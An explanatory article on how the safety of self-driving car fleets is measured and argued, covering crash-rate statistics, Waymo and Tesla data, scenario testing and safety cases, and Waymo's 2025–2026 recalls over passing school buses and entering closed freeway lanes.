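The number of people a fleet of self-driving cars will injure depends on roads, weather and other drivers as well as on the cars, so nobody can calculate it from the design. A company can instead count the fleet's crashes and compare the rate with a target. Whether the cars pass depends partly on the target chosen.

### Three risk targets

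A company might aim for its cars to be no worse than human drivers, to do more good than harm, or to impose no unreasonable risk on any group of people. The same fleet can meet one of these targets and fail another, as these invented figures show.

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 25 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 25 |
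| Everyone | 100 | 70 |

The fleet does more good than harm because it injures 30 fewer people. But it injures two-thirds more cyclists, who could fairly call the extra risk unreasonable. The fleet is "no worse than human drivers" if that means average drivers, but it would be worse than careful and competent drivers if they injured only 60 people over the same distance.

The car industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026). Low total risk doesn't guarantee that. If a company knew of a dangerous defect and could fix it cheaply, most people would think it unreasonable to leave it, even if the company's cars were safe on average. People also worry about harms that crash targets leave out. At British public workshops in 2018 and 2019, one woman asked how she could be sure of her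 safety in a shared driverless car late at night.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Deaths are hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). If a given rate would make that chance less than 5%, a record with no deaths is good evidence against that rate. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With no events in N miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

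r ≤ 3/N.

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to the historical US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. NHTSA (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, which lowers the distance to 272 million miles.

More recent figures cover only part of a year. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which would lower the distance to 267 million miles.

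A safe fleet could easily fail this test. Over 272 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths and have a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After one death, the fleet would need 431 million miles in total to support the same claim. Supporting a claim that a fleet meets a stricter limit, such as one fatal crash in 500 million kilometres, would take 1.5 billion kilometres (about 930 million miles) without a fatal crash.

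### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, very close to the distance in RAND's calculation. That distance alone doesn't show that they kill fewer people than human drivers, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers the distance still too short to give a statistically significant one. Its most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries.

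| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, which comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes motorways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

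Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as they did, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

Serious crashes are still too rare for data from a single city to show much. Waymo (2026) estimates that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had none, but typical drivers would also have had about a 30% chance of having none over that distance.

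Injury crashes are common enough to compare by type.

| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

On these figures, Waymo's fleet doesn't have the problem of the invented fleet, which protected car occupants while injuring more cyclists. Its smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In these, the other driver usually runs into the robotaxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies. The driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind,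 while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

A car that brakes abruptly could cause other vehicles to hit it from behind, and the ratio would then make it look better than it is. Jang sees no sign of this, because the driverless cars hit from behind were not unusually likely to be stationary. This is weak evidence, because a car that has just braked hard may still be moving.

Waymo's safety researchers had earlier reported results by crash type after 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They also found their largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an outside check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to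 the police, and counted 64 over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The 68% reduction varied a lot between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but they cover a different kind of crash and a longer period. Both studies found about 80% fewer injury crashes overall, so the general result doesn't depend on trusting Waymo's analysis.

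### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all drivers on the road, so its results can't show whether the cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. In simulated tests, the company compares them with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

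Robotaxis are also newer than most cars. Researchers can partly account for this by comparing their insurance claims with those of recent models only. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

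The human injury rate includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities.

Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have also fallen by 82%. This is a good reply, although airbag deployment indicates how hard a crash was, not whether anyone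 was hurt.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. Crash rates per trip and per mile can differ because a robotaxi also drives empty between passengers. If half of its miles were empty, it would drive two miles for every mile it carried someone, and the 82% reduction per mile would become 64% per passenger mile. That would still be a large benefit, but the equivalent human-driven trip might be in a taxi, and there are no public taxi crash rates that cover many kinds of crash.

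### Tesla and other fleets

Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study that published its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi developer, but couldn't calculate crash rates without those companies' mileage.

Tesla's AI chief said in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even a perfect record over that distance would prove little, because human drivers would average 1.5 police-reportable crashes over 380,000 miles at the rate in the IIHS study, and would have none about 21% of the time.

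*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 24 driverless crashes in Tesla's NHTSA filings from May to the end of September, over nearly 2 million driverless miles. That is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study. But the filings include minor crashes, and IIHS judged that only 22% of the public-road crashes it examined were serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles, and would look safer than human drivers. Neither rate is reliable. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in 2025, so the share of serious crashes is probably higher than 22%, and with only five crashes the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles.

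Earlier figures for Tesla describe a different service, because the period covered by Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) began with human safety monitors in the cars. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own measure, human drivers were four times safer, and by NHTSA's measure the gap was wider.

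Companies also fill in the federal forms differently. To mark a driverless crash, Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, but Cruise entered "remote". When Jang searched the 2021–2024 crashes for "none", 455 of the 456 results were Waymo's. According to Motorhead, a remote employee was steering in five Tesla crashes, but Tesla reported that the automated system was engaged. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash also makes the self-driving cars look worse, because fleets tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

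Tesla publishes far more data on the version of its software that a human driver supervises. It advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, according to Motorhead. Tesla's *Article 39* makes a closer comparison, reporting 40–69% fewer major collisions than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the cars in the US average are more than 12 years old and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery". All these figures measure the software and an attentive person together, so they can't show how the software would do alone.

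### What a low crash rate cannot rule out

Waymo's crash rate combines data from many versions of its software. If a new version covered a tenth of the miles and crashed three times as often as the old one, the combined rate would rise by only 20%. Testing each version separately would take too long. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, one version would need about 16 months to cover 272 million miles, and engineers would probably have replaced it by then.

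New roads raise the same difficulty. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, where its cars have driven little, and covers no city that gets much snow. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 2 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and nearly 7 in San Francisco. A company can't assume that its improvement over human drivers will be the same in a city where driving is very different.

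A single failure could also affect many cars. Suppose a faulty update or a cyberattack killed 100 people once every billion miles on average. The fleet would average 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the US rate, yet it would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without such a disaster. The 3/N rule puts an upper limit on the rate of events, so it limits the death rate only if we assume that no single event will kill many people.

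Finally, cars can break the law without crashing, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles, three videos and no crashes. A car may speed past a school hundreds of times before a child steps out, and until then the speeding doesn't show up in the crash rate.

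### Safety in numbers and safety by design

People in the industry disagree about how much to rely on numbers. Interviews with 50 developers, researchers and policymakers between 2019 and 2021 revealed two ways of thinking. In the first, "safety-in-numbers", people see self-driving cars as the solution to a known problem, human error, and look for statistics that show progress. In the second, "safety-by-design", they regard the car as a dangerous machine until its makers can explain why it is safe.

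One engineer on the design side argued that somebody in the company has to sign off the system, and that nobody could do so for a neural network whose decisions they couldn't explain. An AI specialist reasonably countered that driving software is like vaccines, which people accept on statistical evidence without understanding how they work.

The vaccine comparison works only while the product stays the same. Doctors give patients the vaccine the trial tested, but a car company changes its software and moves into new cities. Another interviewee said a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would be no help in London. Crash statistics are good evidence about the fleet that produced them. To apply them to next month's fleet, the company needs a reason from the design and from tests to think the two fleets are alike.

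### Scenario tests and simulation

Scenario tests vary a chosen situation on a track or in a simulator, so engineers don't have to wait for rare events. Engineers can also repeat the whole set of tests on every new version of the software.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the software avoids many human mistakes. The test can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because it uses only crashes that human drivers had. In one such mistake, a self-driving car pulled over with a woman underneath it because its collision detector had reported a side impact.

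Developers can estimate how much their list of scenarios leaves out. Suppose they sort a million recorded encounters into types, and 50 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives a chance of about 50 in a million that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type. At five encounters an hour, each car would meet an unseen type about once every 4,000 hours. A fleet driving 17 million miles a month at an average of 30 miles an hour would have about 140 such encounters a month.

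Most would probably be harmless, but the estimate doesn't show which ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developers sort situations into types. If "person crossing the road" is a single type, a woman pushing a bicycle across at night counts as familiar.

A simulator also leaves things out. One safety engineer among the interviewees asked whether anything missing from a simulation would matter on the road. In the Californian track test described earlier, some cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

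Some companies also count near misses and hard braking, which happen often enough to compare software versions within weeks. Tesla reports 74–84% fewer emergency-braking activations with its supervised system than in manually driven Teslas. Fewer activations may mean that there were fewer dangers or that the system missed some, so the measure is useful only if researchers have shown that it predicts crashes.

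### Safety cases and what they can miss

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is "safe enough", then uses crash data to check that its approval process works. If many versions approved this way have gone on to drive well, that is some reason to trust the next approval. This record is weaker evidence when the new version or the new city differs greatly from the earlier ones.

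Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method gives such arguments a stricter form. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) describe its main steps in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A company might start by claiming that its cars are acceptably safe in a city, then define "acceptably safe" as at most half the human rate of injury crashes. It would divide this claim into smaller ones about day and night driving, support each with calculations and evidence, and then look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong. One defeater might be that the company replaced the software halfway through collecting the crash data. The company must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

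This makes gaps easier to see, but somebody still has to think of the defeater. Chen and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide a claim so that nothing relevant is missing. They propose checking each of three phases of development (requirements, testing, and use after release) for six sources of trouble: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. That would produce a long and useful list of prompts, but it can't prove that nothing is missing, because a team could fill in every "environment" heading without considering a flooded hole in the road.

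Whether a team starts with the safety argument or the evidence also matters. Loba and colleagues cite the view that engineers can read ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, as leaving the safety argument until just before release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, can instead be read as basing the whole development on the safety case. A team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument around what it has. If it has 100,000 hours of daytime driving and little at night, it may argue mainly about daytime safety. One interviewed safety engineer wanted companies to start by assuming that the car will kill someone and then look for how that could happen.

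A new design can also introduce a hazard that earlier arguments never considered. Some recent driving models accept spoken or written instructions, so a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote reusable arguments that such a car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They tried these arguments on a research model called SimLingo in nine situations, including overtaking and reversing. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but its stated context is a camera-only car in the CARLA simulator. Without that context, the claim would go far beyond the evidence.

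Loba and colleagues therefore want companies to keep monitoring and revising the argument after release, because a new city or a surprising crash can invalidate a claim that earlier evidence supported.

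## Correcting a specification after the cars are on the road

When self-driving cars do something their developers never intended, the company has to correct them while the fleet is in service. In the United States this can lead to a safety recall, in which the manufacturer reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. Robotaxi companies usually apply the remedy as a software update, so the cars don't have to be taken to a garage. These reports are among the few public documents in which a company explains the rule its cars were following and how it has changed it.

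### From an incident to a correction

Somebody first has to notice the unwanted behaviour. The company then has to find the cause, change a rule or retrain a model, test the change for side effects, release it, and check that it works on the road.

A car that misreads a scene may record nothing unusual, so outsiders sometimes notice the error first. The school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from cameras on its buses and found that Waymo's cars were illegally passing them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district checked only because of a similar incident in Atlanta.

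Finding the cause is harder because a wrong rule, a failure to carry out a good rule and a false assumption about the world can look alike from outside. Waymo's 2026 recalls include a probable example of each.

- **A wrong rule.** On faster roads, cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane could slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had detected the water, so the fault was probably in how they were supposed to respond.
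- **A good rule not carried out.** In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into roadworks. A rule against entering closed roads can't help a car that doesn't know the road is closed.
- **A false assumption.** One car followed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. The software may have assumed that an officer who is out of sight has stopped directing traffic.

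A new rule would help with the flooded lane but do nothing about the missed signs.

### The school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Few traffic rules are clearer. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then started moving again while the signals were still on.

Waymo explains why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These had caused no known trouble like this until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path. The two rules were ranked wrongly for this situation, but the error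 appeared only after a different part of the software changed.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Also in October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The fix stopped the cars from ranking "don't impede other vehicles" above "stay stopped for the bus", and every affected car had it by 17 November.

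This kind of change needs testing for side effects. For example, a car that stays stopped for a school bus might block an ambulance coming up behind it. Waymo reports that it validated the fix before release but doesn't describe the tests.

Releasing an update gradually can reveal a dramatic new fault, but it can't show that the update has fixed a rare existing one. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school-bus fault over about seven weeks. Suppose a tenth of the cars had driven with the update for 12 days. At the old rate, those cars together would have averaged about 0.3 citations, so they would have had a 75% chance of receiving none even if the update did nothing.

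The school district was soon convinced that the update had failed. Its letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November.

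The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it for 3,067 vehicles five days later. The company considered its existing fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

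School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. One of the new cases, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during that stop.

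Correcting the ranking could not have prevented this, because the car was acting on a wrong answer about the bus. It happened at 7:55 a.m., during hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

### What the federal query can and cannot show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that "a majority" of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which the total count is confidential. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it could lead to a new or wider recall.

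Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the behaviour continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year has passed since then. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the fix and 3 a month for ten months after it. Then 30 of the 50 incidents would have come after the fix, even though it cut the monthly rate by 70%. Without the total count and the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the real numbers look like this.

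Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. If true, this is good evidence of improvement. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and the query, excluding the summer holidays, and the district's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about 30 in that time. It would also suggest that the November 2025 update alone was not enough, and that later changes accounted for much of the improvement. But the claim is Waymo's own, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

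The school-bus rule was never in doubt. The cars first broke it because another reasonable rule outranked it, and later broke it at least once because a person gave a wrong answer. The causes of the other incidents since the fix have not been published, so nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can tell whether the remedy is another change to the rules, better recognition of buses or better-trained staff.

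### The closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past closure signs into planned roadworks on a freeway in Phoenix. Five more such events happened on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the cars could respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

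Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April. Driving at speed into a place where people may be working is serious enough to justify an investigation after a single event, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes for its cars entering freeway roadworks. The cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, "and/or" they did not recognise the roadworks. Changing the order of priorities could correct the first fault but not the second, because a car can't apply a rule about roadworks it doesn't recognise.

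Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The company improved recognition, gave roadworks a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a work zone. It also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closure. Making these changes together was a sensible way to reduce the danger quickly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge which change was needed, or which one failed when the problem returned.

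Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 came up behind a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic on a road. It tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

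On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the traffic-break incident also contributed to the order. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned police directing traffic at junctions, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

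Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with Waymo's fifth-generation system and some with its sixth. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed-lane events.

The public record doesn't show whether the autumn events had the same cause as those in May. The cause of the traffic-break incident is also unclear. Perhaps nobody had written a rule for police cars that hold back a whole road, or there was such a rule but the car failed to recognise the police. Or the designers may have assumed that the car should overtake a slow vehicle ahead on a freeway.

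### Comparing the remedies

A company can patch the behaviour, add a monitor, call a human or narrow the operating conditions. Waymo has used all four.

| Remedy | Waymo's example | What must be true for it to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the behaviour | Rank staying stopped for a school bus above not impeding others | The company has found every important cause | New side effects |
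| Add a monitor | Slow down on detecting possible roadworks | The monitor detects what the planner got wrong | False alarms and needless slowing |
| Call a human | Ask whether a bus's signals are active | The answer is correct and arrives in time | Delay and staff |
| Narrow the conditions | Stay off freeways | The car knows where the boundary is | Lost service, and risk moved elsewhere |

A patch is the only one of these that can make the car drive properly in the situation that caused the trouble. But it fixes only the causes engineers have found, and both of Waymo's cases suggest there were others.

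Slowing down in possible roadworks helps even if nobody understands why the car entered them. But the car won't slow down if it doesn't recognise the roadworks, and that failure may have been the original fault.

Remote staff can use judgement that nobody has managed to write down, but they can make mistakes or be overwhelmed, as in the San Francisco power cut. Wrongly telling a car to pass a school bus could kill a child, while an unnecessary wait delays the car by a minute or two. A company could therefore require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but let any one person tell it to wait.

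### Why narrowing gives the firmest limit

A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. For any trip,

P(entering a closed freeway lane) ≤ P(driving onto a freeway despite the ban).

This limit depends on the car's map, its routing software and its estimate of its position. It doesn't depend on whether the original fault was in the priorities, in perception or somewhere nobody has looked, so the company can set it before understanding the cause.

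An operating limit is more reliable when its boundary is easy to recognise. A car can identify freeways from its map and school-run hours from a clock, but weather is harder. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy for the flooded-road fault. Those changes should keep cars away from most floods, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day.

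Narrowing also has drawbacks, which help explain why companies resist it. The hours in the Austin district's demand add up to about a third of the day and include both rush hours. Before Waymo paused freeway driving, it used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Longer trips in those areas will now take more time or not happen.

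Banning Waymo's cars from freeways moves some of the risk elsewhere. On city streets, the cars meet more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. At the rate in Waymo's crash record, a million extra miles there would add about 0.7 injury crashes. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes the ban will prevent. Passengers who switch to human-driven cars take on a risk that won't appear in Waymo's record.

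A ban also prevents a company from collecting the best evidence that a correction works. California's order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo will have to gather its evidence from simulations, test tracks and roads in other states. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the company must provide "sufficient evidence" that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations, but gives no figure for how much is sufficient.

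Any measure of how often cars enter closed roads would have to count closures as well as cars or miles. The 13 events in April and May fell on only three days, because several cars can enter the same closure when the software misinterprets it. By the 3/N rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied closures with no entries. Waymo would have to restart the count after any major software change.
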